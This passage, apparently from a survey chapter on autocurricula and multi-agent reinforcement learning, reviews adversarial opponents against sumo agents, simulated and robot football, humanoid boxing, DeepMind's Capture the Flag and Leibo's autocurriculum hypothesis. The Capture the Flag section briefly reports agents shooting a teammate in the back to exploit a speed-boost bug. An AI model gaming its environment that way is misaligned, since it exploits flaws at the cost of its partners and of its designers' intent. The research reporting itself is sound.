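In sumo, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the new opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling opponent won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had changed the rules so that a wrestler that fell before any contact lost instead of drawing.

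To test whether any strange behaviour would confuse the victims, Gleave and colleagues used opponents that moved at random or lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so unfamiliarity alone wasn't enough in those games. In Kick and Defend, they won 30–50% of games against some victims.

In the next experiment, the runner could not see where the blocker really was. Its inputs always showed the blocker in a typical starting position. If the blocker on the ground had been winning by getting in the runner's way, the runner should have done worse when it couldn't see the blocker.

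| Share of games the blocker won | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Original blocker | 47% | 78% |
| New blocker on the ground | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against the original blocker but won nearly every game against the new one. The new blocker hardly obstructed the runner, and had beaten it only because the sight of the blocker's body made the runner's network produce bad movements. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and found it further from normal against the new opponents than against random ones.

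The attack was much less effective in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues think this is because an ant's joint positions take only 15 numbers to describe, compared with 24 for a humanoid, which gives an opponent fewer ways to produce confusing inputs. But a four-legged body is also harder to knock off balance than a two-legged one, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

More training against the new blocker cut its win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the original blocker. Training against both blockers reduced the forgetting. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. It worked at least as well as before, but this time the blocker had to trip the runner with its body. They took this as a sign that repeated retraining might eventually remove the attacks that work only by confusing the runner.

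The agents seem to have learned some general skills. The runner coped with random and limp blockers, and the wrestler withstood gusts of wind. But the agents had trained only against opponents produced by self-play, and a modest search outside that set found opponents that easily beat some of the agents. Researchers later found similar weaknesses in Go programs that play better than any human.

### From chasing the ball to passing it

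Football adds teammates. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) simplified the players' bodies to study teamwork in pairs. Each player was a sphere with a box for a head and two fixed arms. It could only speed up or slow down, turn and jump, and it kicked the ball by spinning.

Liu and colleagues used population-based training, in which many agents learn at once and copies of stronger agents, with slightly altered settings, replace weaker ones. Each match drew four players at random from a population of 32. Besides rewards for goals, players got small rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opposing goal. The settings included the weight on each of these rewards. Agents kept their settings by winning matches, so training could reduce the weight on a reward that had stopped helping.

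The players first moved at random and then chased the ball. Later the weight on running to the ball fell, teammates spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. In a test position that favoured passing, an early version of one agent always tried to dribble past two opponents. A much later version looked for its teammate, even though there was no specific reward for passing. Teammates shared the reward for goals, so cooperation also directly helped each agent earn reward.

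Liu and colleagues ran a million matches among ten teams trained by different methods and found three that formed a cycle, so the teams had no simple order of strength. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B did so in 71.1% of its games against C, and C in 65.3% of its games against A. A chess-style rating system had ranked B first and A only fifth.

### Human movement in a humanoid body

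The next version gave each player a humanoid body with 56 controllable joint movements. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, did not expect competition to teach such a body to run, so they trained it in three stages:

1. Networks imitated short clips from about an hour and three quarters of recorded human football movement. A single controller then learned to reproduce all of them. From then on, the players chose among human-like movements instead of setting each joint directly.
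2. Players practised four drills: following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target.
3. Populations of 16 players competed in two-a-side matches. A penalty kept their behaviour close to the drills, and they still got small rewards for approaching the ball and sending it towards goal.

In the first 24 hours of matches, players became faster and got better at getting up, and teammates crowded around the ball. Teamwork developed afterwards. By the end of six weeks, teams had exactly one player near the ball more than 85% of the time, and about 40% of passes went further than 10 metres.

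Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the training. Without the drills, players in two of three runs crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. With the drills but rewards only for goals, players could score but could not get up after a fall. So competition could not replace the preparation, even with a controller built from human movement. Adding rewards for passing to teammates and spreading out made the teams slightly worse, which fits the idea that matches taught teamwork better than a designer's rewards did. All the versions trained through competition, so the comparison shows the effects of the drills and extra rewards but not of competition itself.

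Human recordings are not always necessary. Using a different learning method, *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch (2021)* reports dribbling, feinting and team play in the simpler football game after three training stages: a player alone, then one against one, then two against two. In the later stages, the opponents were experts from the stage before, so the designer again set part of the curriculum.

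### Small robots on a real pitch

DeepMind later had real robots play one-against-one football. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science Robotics* in 2024) used commercial robots 51 centimetres tall with 20 motorised joints. All the training took place in simulation. On the real pitch, each robot received the positions of the ball and its opponent from cameras around the edge.

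Two networks first learned separate skills. One learned to get up by passing through poses from the manufacturer's script, and the other learned to score against an untrained opponent that fell over almost at once. A single agent then learned to imitate both and improved through self-play. Further rewards encouraged forward speed and an upright posture and discouraged movements that broke the knee gears. To prepare the agent for real robots, Haarnoja and colleagues varied the floor friction, added weights and delays, and pushed the simulated robot at random. Agents trained without this preparation fell every one or two steps on the real pitch.

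The real robots walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for a scripted controller, and got up in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52. In a test of getting up and scoring within ten seconds, they succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation. In all ten trials where an opponent had the ball, the agent walked between the ball and its own goal before approaching, a defensive move that nobody had programmed.

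Haarnoja and colleagues also tested what self-play added. They trained some agents through self-play and others directly against six fixed opponents, then played both kinds against those six. The self-play agents did slightly better, although they had not trained against those opponents. Since the drills and rewards were the same in both cases, this is some of the clearest evidence in the football work that competition itself helped.

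In self-play, the football agents faced only the earliest quarter of their saved versions, because using all of them made learning unstable. Sumo humanoids had done best with the newest half. This may be because the football agents could already walk and kick when self-play began, so their early versions were more capable. They relied heavily on this earlier training. Without it, they either rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg or, with the extra rewards, got up and stood still.

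### Boxing humanoids in 2026

Much of the recent work with larger humanoids follows a similar plan, in which a controller trained on human movement handles balance and self-play builds on that controller. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control (2026)* describes two-agent combat of this kind, and *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control (2026)* describes a boxing match in which players lose points when hit in the head or torso. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data (2026)*, "self-play" refers to a test rather than to training. Two simulated copies of a trained robot kept up rallies of up to 25 shots.

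*RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the parts of such a system. It used about 30 minutes of movement data from professional boxers, half of it mirror images. A simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, first learned to imitate the boxers, then to hit a stationary opponent, and finally to compete. In the last stage, each agent learned to beat its opponent while a second network imitated the agent's own past behaviour, which kept old strategies in use. A robot lost when anything but its feet touched the ground.

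Competition clearly helped. Boxers trained with even the simplest form of self-play, always against the latest opponent, won 70% of bouts against boxers trained with a fixed opponent. The full method beat simple self-play 76% of the time, and Yin and colleagues report that simple self-play had been going in cycles. The human movement data seems to have mattered more than competition. Boxers trained by simple self-play with the movement controller won 99% of bouts against self-play boxers that controlled their joints directly, and 85% when the direct-control boxers were rewarded for moving like the recordings. Without practice against a stationary opponent, the share of punches that landed fell from 69% to 5%.

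All these figures come from simulation. Yin and colleagues also had two real G1 robots box in a room with motion-tracking cameras, but they give no win rates for those bouts. The robots kept their balance while making contact with each other.

A newer system did well without an improving opponent. *HoloBoxing* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with a general movement controller and trained a boxer for seven minutes, mostly against a frozen copy of itself that had learned only to face a passive opponent. Another version trained for 21 minutes. In a simulated league of six agents, the 21-minute version came first, winning 41 of its 50 bouts, and the seven-minute version came second, just ahead of RoboStriker.

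The league does not show that self-play is useless for boxing. The seven minutes exclude the controller's training, some of the movement data came from RoboStriker, and Ma and colleagues tested RoboStriker in their own arena without retraining it for the new conditions. Two of the six agents were deliberately weakened versions of HoloBoxing, and half of the seven-minute version's 26 wins came against them. RoboStriker won six of its ten bouts against the seven-minute version and landed 85 scoring hits to its opponent's 4. But RoboStriker also fell six times in those bouts, while its opponent fell twice, and a fall could end the bout. Four of the seven-minute version's wins came without a scoring hit.

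## Teamwork in Capture the Flag, 2018–2019

Shortly before its football experiments, DeepMind trained a population of agents to play Capture the Flag inside Quake III Arena, a first-person video game from 1999. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues reported the results in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), and the journal *Science* published the work in 2019. The agents beat experienced human players, and some of their habits looked like teamwork.

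### The game

In Capture the Flag, two teams of two players compete, and each team has a base with a flag. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it and scores by carrying it back to their own flag, which must be at its base, so a team has to defend its own flag as well as steal the other one. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

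Fifteen times a second, each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel image from its player's viewpoint and chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It could not send messages to its teammate. The indoor maps were mazes newly generated for every game, and the outdoor maps came from a set of about 1,000 hilly landscapes, so memorising a route helped little.

A match's result is a poor training signal because it arrives after 4,500 actions and doesn't show which of them helped. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Jaderberg and colleagues used, a win 30 seconds away counts for about 1% as much as an immediate one. An agent that played against itself with this reward alone learned nothing.

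### Learning to win, and learning what to reward

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once. For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then three more, favouring agents that the first had an even chance of beating. Compared with an evenly matched agent, one that the first would beat in two out of three games was about 61% as likely to be picked, and one it would beat in five out of six was about 14% as likely. The system then randomly split the four into teams, so an agent's teammate in one game could be its opponent in the next.

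The estimated chances came from Elo ratings, the system used in chess, extended to teams:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here P is a team's chance of winning, and D is the sum of its members' ratings minus the sum of the other team's. If both members are rated 100 points higher than their opponents, D is 200 and the team should win 76% of the time.

Training had an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, each agent learned by reinforcement learning from its own internal rewards. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, getting tagged or seeing a teammate score, and each agent had its own reward value for each kind. The researchers made the values positive for events that helped the team and negative for events that hurt it, but the initial sizes were random.

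The outer loop adjusted these tables by population-based training, which DeepMind also used for its football players. Winning affected the agents only through this loop. If an agent's rating was far enough below another's, it copied the other agent's network, reward table and settings, such as the learning rate. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5% chance of changing, usually by a fifth up or down, and the agent played at least 1,000 games before the next change.

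The rewards changed over the 450,000 games of training, or about four years of play. Early on, agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. An agent's goals within a game therefore changed during training, as did its opponents. This is a little closer to natural selection than training with one fixed reward, although the final test was always winning.

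### Why a single agent learned less

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a single agent against itself using Quake's standard points, such as 6 for a capture and 1 for picking up a flag. It improved at first but levelled off below strong human players. To see which parts of the full method mattered, they tested several versions of it on "fetch", Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent collected as many flags as they could on unfamiliar maps, without having practised fetch before.

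| Training method | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| One agent in self-play, Quake's points | 9 |
| Population, Quake's points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, two-speed network | 37 |

One part of the two-speed network updates at every step and another updates more slowly, which helps the network use memory and carry out longer sequences of actions. The same kind of agent trained only on fetch collected 44 flags, so most of the skill carried over from the competitive game.

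The first two rows don't isolate the benefit of varied partners and opponents, because the population also tuned its learning settings during training. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, ran a cleaner test in a simple grid version of Capture the Flag, varying the number of agents that trained together on a single map. One agent training by self-play reached an Elo rating of 751, two agents reached 936 and sixteen reached 1,145, so nearly half of the gain came from adding the second agent.

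Varying the maps helped more. McKee and colleagues trained lone agents on different numbers of maps, then tested them on a map they had all seen. Agents trained on 100 maps rated 641 points higher than agents trained on that map alone, and the gain was larger on unfamiliar maps. The researchers suggest that a single large map may be hard to learn because rewards are rare and there are no easier maps to start with. If so, the map generator in DeepMind's experiment may have supplied a good part of the curriculum that people credit to competition.

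### Playing against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games played in five tournaments, with eight people in each. After two practice games against scripted bots, each person played seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, some human and some artificial. Nobody told them which players were human, and they could not talk to one another.

On average, a pair of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when teamed with an agent, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. *The Verge*, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind's AI Agents Exceed 'Human-Level' Gameplay In Quake III*, gives overall win probabilities of 74% for teams of agents, 52% for strong human players and 43% for average ones. These presumably combine games with every kind of teammate and opponent.

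A chart published with the final results in *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) shows the agents passing the average human rating after about 100,000 games and the strong human rating after about 180,000. The agents finished near 1,600, on a scale where one of the better scripted bots is normally set at 1,000. Because the bots did not learn, the steady rise is good evidence that the agents were improving and not just cycling through strategies.

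The agents reacted faster than humans, trying to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559. They were also more accurate, succeeding in 80% of their attempts, compared with 48%. Humans had a sharper picture and finer control, and made many more long-range tags. When Jaderberg and colleagues discarded some of the agents' successful tags to bring their accuracy down to 40%, the agents' win rate against a scripted bot team fell from 100% to 90%. The researchers later trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of games against these agents, so fast reactions explain only part of the agents' success.

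Two professional games testers found another weakness by practising against the same pair of agents on one complicated map. They were allowed to talk, and they drew maps of the agents' favourite routes and planned around them. After six hours they could win consistently. The agents were no longer learning, so they could not adapt to the testers, like the sumo wrestlers that Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against. Here, though, most of what the testers had learned did not help on new maps. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

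### Habits that came and went

Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second pieces to find recurring behaviour. They described each moment with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the teammate was visible and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each piece into 128 numbers, and a clustering method sorted the pieces into 32 groups of similar play. The researchers interpreted the groups and counted how often each occurred at different points in training.

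Agents learned early to camp in the opponents' base, where they could take the flag as soon as it reappeared after a capture. Only agents with the two-speed network did this. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to agents learning more complementary roles. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, as the penalty for opposing captures grew.

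That explanation is plausible, but the recordings show two copies of the same agent playing together. Copies that start near each other and prefer the same routes would often look as if one were following the other. The finished agents also played less like people than earlier versions did: the profile of human play was closest to that of the agents after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the agents also had a seemingly uncooperative habit of shooting a teammate in the back to exploit a bug that gave a speed boost.

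The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could read the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions about the game from the activity of an agent's network. They applied each question at five points in time. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. This shows that the agent had information about its teammate, but a classifier cannot show whether the agent used that information to choose its actions. The neuron may also have been responding partly to the flag status displayed on the screen.

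### Was it teamwork?

In the New York Times article *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, argued that the agents were not really collaborating because they only responded to what happened in the game, whereas human players exchange messages. Jaderberg replied that an agent can wait in the opponents' base only if it relies on its teammates.

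Riedl's standard seems too strict, since two people can carry a sofa together without speaking. But waiting for a flag is also weak evidence of teamwork, because it could help an agent with any partner that occasionally scores. Stronger evidence would be an agent changing its behaviour in response to what its partner was doing. The New York Times reports an example of this, in which agents raced to the opponents' base when a teammate was about to score.

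The Elo ratings can't establish whether the agents worked as a team. Jaderberg and colleagues mixed their agents with humans, scripted bots and differently trained agents, and their agents still won more often. But the Elo formula adds up the ratings of a team's members and has no term for how well they work together, so an agent that ignored its partner and captured many flags would also get a high rating.

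In a survey after the tournament, the human players rated the agents as more collaborative than the other humans. The players may have liked having a strong partner, and the ban on talking probably made the humans seem less collaborative than usual. People have been less happy with artificial partners in some other games. MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a study of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which some participants hated working with their AI partner and self-described experts gave up on it more often. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, warn that agents trained to win can take over the game and make it worse for their human teammates.

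### Cooperating with strangers

Agents trained by self-play can fail to cooperate with partners from other training runs. Suppose two agents approach each other in a corridor and get a reward if they pass without colliding. They can both keep left or both keep right, and either rule works. Agents that train together will settle on one rule, but agents from two separate runs have an even chance of following different ones. With ten equally good rules, they would clash nine times in ten. The penalty kick doesn't have this problem, because a kicker who chooses each side half the time scores half the time against any goalkeeper.

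Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with a new partner without practice. Researchers usually test it through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that agents can fail this test even if their training runs differed only in random seed. The 30 Capture the Flag agents trained with many partners, but those partners came from the same run and copied one another. Jaderberg and colleagues list keeping such a population diverse as an unsolved problem.

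McKee and colleagues found a related problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Cooks trained only in the test kitchen worked fairly well together there, but teams generally did worse when only one cook had been trained this way. Larger training populations helped in Overcooked but made no measurable difference in a game about avoiding traffic collisions.

Training with more varied partners is still a common remedy, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that it often fails to produce reliable cooperation with new partners. Their method blocks some of the game's states to create virtual variations of it, which exposes agents to many kinds of imperfect partner. It also worked well with humans. Varied environments can help even without varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI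 Coordination* (2026) describes work by Jha and colleagues in which a single self-playing agent cooperated better with unfamiliar partners after training across many generated environments. This makes it more plausible that the random maps in Capture the Flag helped the agents play with people.

Another approach is to let an agent adjust to its partner during play. *CooT* (2025) does this with a network that learns from the interaction so far. Coordination is harder in larger groups, because agents have to work with familiar teammates and strangers at once. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in kitchens with up to five cooks and found that self-play agents coordinated less well than agents trained for such mixed groups.

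Language models still have this problem, even though they learn from human writing and might be expected to share human conventions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in very simple games designed to isolate particular coordination problems. The models struggled, largely because they understood the coordination problem poorly and reasoned badly about what their partners believed. They also made poor use of word meanings, which could have helped them settle on the same choice.

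## The autocurriculum hypothesis of 2019

The sumo wrestlers and the Capture the Flag teams both learned from their opponents, but each experiment covered only a few games. In March 2019, Leibo and three DeepMind colleagues drew on both experiments in a paper they called a manifesto, which proposed a general account of where new behaviour comes from. They hypothesised that, under certain conditions, the challenges in an autocurriculum grow more complex, and the learners have to keep accumulating innovations.

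### The problem problem

The argument starts with a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to many different and complex environments. If that is right, an agent can become only as clever as its environments require, and researchers have to keep building new ones. This is slow work, much like designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

Their example is a person alone with a Go board, a grid of 19 by 19 points, who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place 72 stones along the entire edge, which encloses the other 289 points. A player who has found this solution has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way, and the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

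The example somewhat exaggerates the disadvantage of learning alone. Go has a capture rule that the one-player version lacks, and some one-person problems, such as finding mathematical proofs, don't run out. Still, Leibo and colleagues think a similar process solved the "problem problem" in nature, because each species' innovations changed the environment of the others. For instance, photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the early atmosphere, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it.

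### Strategies and skills

Suppose a goalkeeper always stays on the line, and a striker scores with 30% of shots, whether low or chipped over the keeper. The striker has no reason to practise chips. Then the keeper learns to rush out, and low shots score 10% of the time while chips score 50%. Chipping is now the better strategy, but the striker still has to learn how to chip well. Leibo and colleagues call the decision to chip a strategic choice, and the rule for carrying it out an implementation policy.

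In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent has to choose between exploiting the best action it knows and exploring actions that look worse but might turn out better. In an autocurriculum, an agent can keep doing whatever looks best and still meet new situations, because its rivals' changes of strategy change which action is best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". For example, a striker doesn't need curiosity to try chipping the ball once low shots stop working.

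Exploration by exploitation only partly solves the problem of discovering complex behaviour, because a striker who never chips the ball, even by accident, can't learn to chip it well. It therefore works best when each change in a rival's behaviour is small enough that the agent already does something, at least occasionally, that partly works against it.

### Competition and crowding

The manifesto distinguishes challenges by where they come from. An exogenous challenge comes from competition with others at the same level, such as another player or another species. The arms races of Dawkins and Krebs and the ratchet that Humphrey proposed for human intelligence are exogenous autocurricula.

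Competition can also come from crowding. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method on the idea of Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in 1798 that higher incomes lead to larger populations. Agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one neural network. They play on many "islands", each running its own copy of the game. After an episode, a species sends more of its members to island i in future if

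φᵢ − η ln μᵢ

is above the species' average across the islands. Here φᵢ is the average reward its members earned on that island, and μᵢ is the share of its members assigned there. The second term is larger when the share is small, which keeps a few members on unpopular islands, and η sets its strength. Success on an island therefore makes the island more crowded, and a strategy that worked for a few agents may stop working for many. The total population is constant, to limit the computing cost, so islands gain only the members that other islands lose.

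The researchers tested the method on a game called Clamity. Each agent starts as a clam larva that can swim. Once it settles, it can't move again, but it grows a shell and earns reward by filtering food. Patches of extra nutrients lie more than ten steps away, out of sight. Swimming for ten steps takes only about 4% of a 250-step episode, but a larva that has never found a patch experiences only the lost feeding time. Agents trained alone settled at once.

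When many larvae start together, those whose shells touch earn nothing, so larvae do better by swimming away from the crowd, and some reach the patches. Agents trained this way kept going to the patches even when tested alone. Agents trained alone with an added reward for curiosity found the patches only occasionally.

This is good evidence for exploration by exploitation, since the patches were just as valuable to the lone agents that never learned to reach them. It is weaker evidence for changing population sizes, because agents trained in a constant crowd of 32 also found the patches, although less consistently, and later went back to settling at once. The researchers had also designed a game in which fleeing the crowd leads towards the reward. The game has one best solution, and a lone agent that finds it has nothing more to discover.

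A second game rewarded agents for eating one type of shrub repeatedly. Shrubs of different types suppressed each other's growth, so an agent that ate only one type helped those that ate the other. Four species earned more reward than one, both in total and per agent. A single network would have had to learn both diets and when to use each, whereas separate species could specialise.

### Keeping a group together

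An endogenous challenge comes from conflict inside a group. Leibo and colleagues compare it to cancer, in which cells multiply at the expense of the body. In human groups, the conflict is usually a social dilemma, where each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off if nobody did.

Suppose 20 villagers share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 10 coins but damages the grass, which costs each villager 1 coin. Every villager gains 9 coins by adding a cow, but if all 20 do so, each earns 10 and loses 20. The village can solve this by fining people who add cows. Somebody then has to watch the pasture, and each villager would prefer to leave that to the others. If the village hires watchmen, somebody has to make sure they do their job.

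Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one social dilemma creates another, which they call the "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas. They suggest that the resulting challenges could grow steadily in scope and complexity as a society builds institutions (systems of rules, norms or beliefs) to deal with them. Competition between groups can help, because a group that controls its internal conflicts is more likely to beat its rivals. In 2019 there was little evidence of this from learning agents, though in one earlier experiment some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource.

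Some theorists have proposed ways to end the chain. Punishing people may take little effort, for example, or people may behave well in one setting to protect their reputation in another. Leibo and colleagues reply that monitoring often takes a lot of effort, and that people have a reason to fake a good reputation. These replies show that new dilemmas can arise, but not that each is harder than the last. Checking on two watchmen may be much easier than watching 20 villagers, in which case the dilemmas would soon become negligible. The manifesto lists a formal statement of the no-free-lunch property, and experiments to test it, as unfinished work.

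### Cycles and cultural memory

Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the problem problem, and answer "Perhaps not." One reason is that agents can cycle through the same strategies, especially when they forget how to beat old ones. But forgetting is not always harmful. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard opening patterns that human players use and later dropped some of them for new variations, presumably because the new ones were better.

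Competition also can't explain by itself why humans accumulated so much more technology than other animals, which compete too. Leibo and colleagues propose that the difference is an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets people avoid repeating old cycles and build on earlier innovations. They describe two feedback loops that could have strengthened it:

- As a population grows, people compete harder for resources and innovate. Others copy the useful innovations, which allows the population to grow further. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill when one expert dies.
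- Groups punish their most aggressive members, and over generations people become more tolerant. This makes it easier for language to develop, and language helps groups to spread reputations and coordinate punishment.

The first loop stops if the population reaches a limit that no further innovation can overcome. Leibo and colleagues think the second loop might accumulate institutions indefinitely.

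### What would count against the hypothesis

A single game in which learning stops can't refute the hypothesis, because it holds only that autocurricula "sometimes" produce growing complexity, "under certain conditions". But experiments can test its implications. Agents with adapting rivals should learn skills that equally experienced agents don't learn alone or against fixed opponents. New skills should stop appearing soon after the rivals stop adapting. A memory of past strategies should let agents progress in some cases where they would otherwise cycle through the same strategies. The hypothesis would be in doubt if agents regularly learned just as much from fixed opponents, or if agents with varied rivals, long memories and rich environments still repeatedly stopped developing new behaviour.

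The experiments with simulated bodies mostly support the view that training against rivals that adapt is an advantage, though the size of the advantage varies. Self-play clearly helped the boxing robots but helped the football robots only slightly.

A social network for AI agents offers indirect evidence of what happens without adaptation. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook, where more than two million agents based on language models post, comment and vote. New phrases kept appearing, old ones kept disappearing, and posts stayed varied. But the agents hardly changed in response to feedback or to one another, no agent kept its influence for long, and little of the new material built on what came before. This fits the hypothesis only loosely, because the agents weren't training to win anything.

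*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the manifesto, tested cultural memory more directly. It trained successive generations of agents from scratch. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, constantly at the start of training and not at all by the end, but got no reward for copying it. On a task of learning a digit sequence, agents soon did better than a single agent trained for as long as five generations. In another version, agents first practised learning from a demonstrator. When that demonstrator was too accurate, later generations did worse because the agents relied too much on copying.

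The results support the value of memory but provide little evidence about competition, because the tasks had no opponents and the researchers chose which agent the next generation would watch. Resetting part of a single agent's network also helped, so some of the benefit came from starting with fresh weights. In a route-planning task, most of the improvement came in the first two generations.

The claim about human uniqueness has held up less well. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that other species also accumulate changes and pass them on faithfully. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex. But animal cultures eventually stop developing, and Morgan suggests this is because animals can't easily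 imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. If so, a long memory isn't enough, because what a learner can build from its memories also matters.

### Are new problems harder?

The manifesto's definition of a challenge does not require each new challenge to be harder than the last. When the goalkeeper in the penalty game switches sides, the kicker has a new problem that is exactly as easy as the old one. Lippi, Mariani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development*, overlook this when they describe autocurricula as "triggering a continuous increase in complexity of behaviour", though they add that nobody yet understands what drives the process.

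Historians of technology face the same difficulty. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that evidence that new inventions built on old ones, as with steam engines and transistors, does not show that inventions became more complex. Problems can also become harder too quickly. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that when a language model sets its own tasks without a reliable measure of success, the tasks may swing between trivial and too difficult.

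We have more reason to expect difficulty to rise when old strategies stay in use. A goalkeeper who faces only chips can learn one reply, but one who may also face low shots and dribbles has to tell them apart and learn a reply to each. Each new strategy makes the whole task harder if it needs a different reply. Remembering old strategies is therefore more important to the hypothesis than competition alone.

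### Does competition create possibilities or reveal them?

Neither Go nor Clamity shows competition adding anything to what the rules permit. The rules of Go allowed every position before anyone played the game, and competition made some of them worth reaching. In Clamity, the crowd led larvae to patches that the designers had put there.

Oxygen is a better example of creation, because photosynthesis physically changed the world later organisms lived in. In most games that agents play, the environment resets after each episode and only the agents' policies persist. An opponent's new strategy creates a new problem, but the same simulator still limits the possible solutions.

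Discovering what an environment already makes possible can still take a very long time. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes improving tools that use known natural effects from finding new effects to use, and attributes the open-endedness of human culture to finding new effects. The laws of physics don't change when people discover how to use them. On this view, open-endedness depends on how much agents can still discover in their environment, and a simulator with a few kinds of object contains far less to discover than nature does.

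Leibo later became more doubtful about competition between two sides. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, he and his co-authors (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin et al., 2024) argue that as players of two-player zero-sum games improve, the strategies left to them shrink to a small set that beat one another in cycles. They think innovations can keep building on each other only in other kinds of interaction, and say that existing multi-agent algorithms had not achieved this. They now want to combine competition with social relationships, language and culture. They keep the central idea that other agents supply new problems, but give up most of the hope that an arms race alone could be enough.

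### Asking for reusable skills

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, object to measuring progress by harder tasks or stronger policies, because an agent may succeed at each new task by learning another trick that works nowhere else. They want agents to learn a small set of "primitives", basic operations such as comparing two things or checking a result, together with rules for combining them. If P is the set of primitives and C the set of rules, L(P, C) is everything an agent can build by applying the rules repeatedly. For example, zero and the rule "add one" produce all the natural numbers.

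As this example shows, it is easy to get an unlimited number of combinations, so Momennejad and Raileanu also ask for as few primitives as possible and for evidence that agents reuse them. An agent that has learned on land to search for an object, approach it and check the result should be able to do the same underwater by replacing walking with swimming. One measure they propose counts how often a primitive appears in different families of tasks. They report no experiments, so it is still unknown whether training for reuse would keep innovation going longer than competition does.

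Earlier results partly support their criticism. The sumo wrestlers and runners had learned impressive skills but lost to opponents that knelt or lay on the ground. But most of the Capture the Flag agents' skill carried over to collecting flags without opponents, so competition can produce skills that are useful outside it, at least in a closely related game.

Some newer systems organise training around skills. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), the instructions for choosing new skills favour a complex skill only when the agent has reliably learned its prerequisites. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) keeps a library of skills, improves or removes old ones, and adds new ones if their wording differs enough from that of existing skills. This is a weak test of novelty, since two descriptions of the same skill can use different words. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal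 LLMs* (2026) uses a model that watches video of agents playing StarCraft tasks and helps choose their training. It reports better results than curricula based on learning signals alone. These systems may make it more likely that one skill leads to another, but they do so by bringing back part of the teacher's job that an autocurriculum was meant to make unnecessary.

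## OpenAI's hide-and-seek: the game, the training and the six strategies

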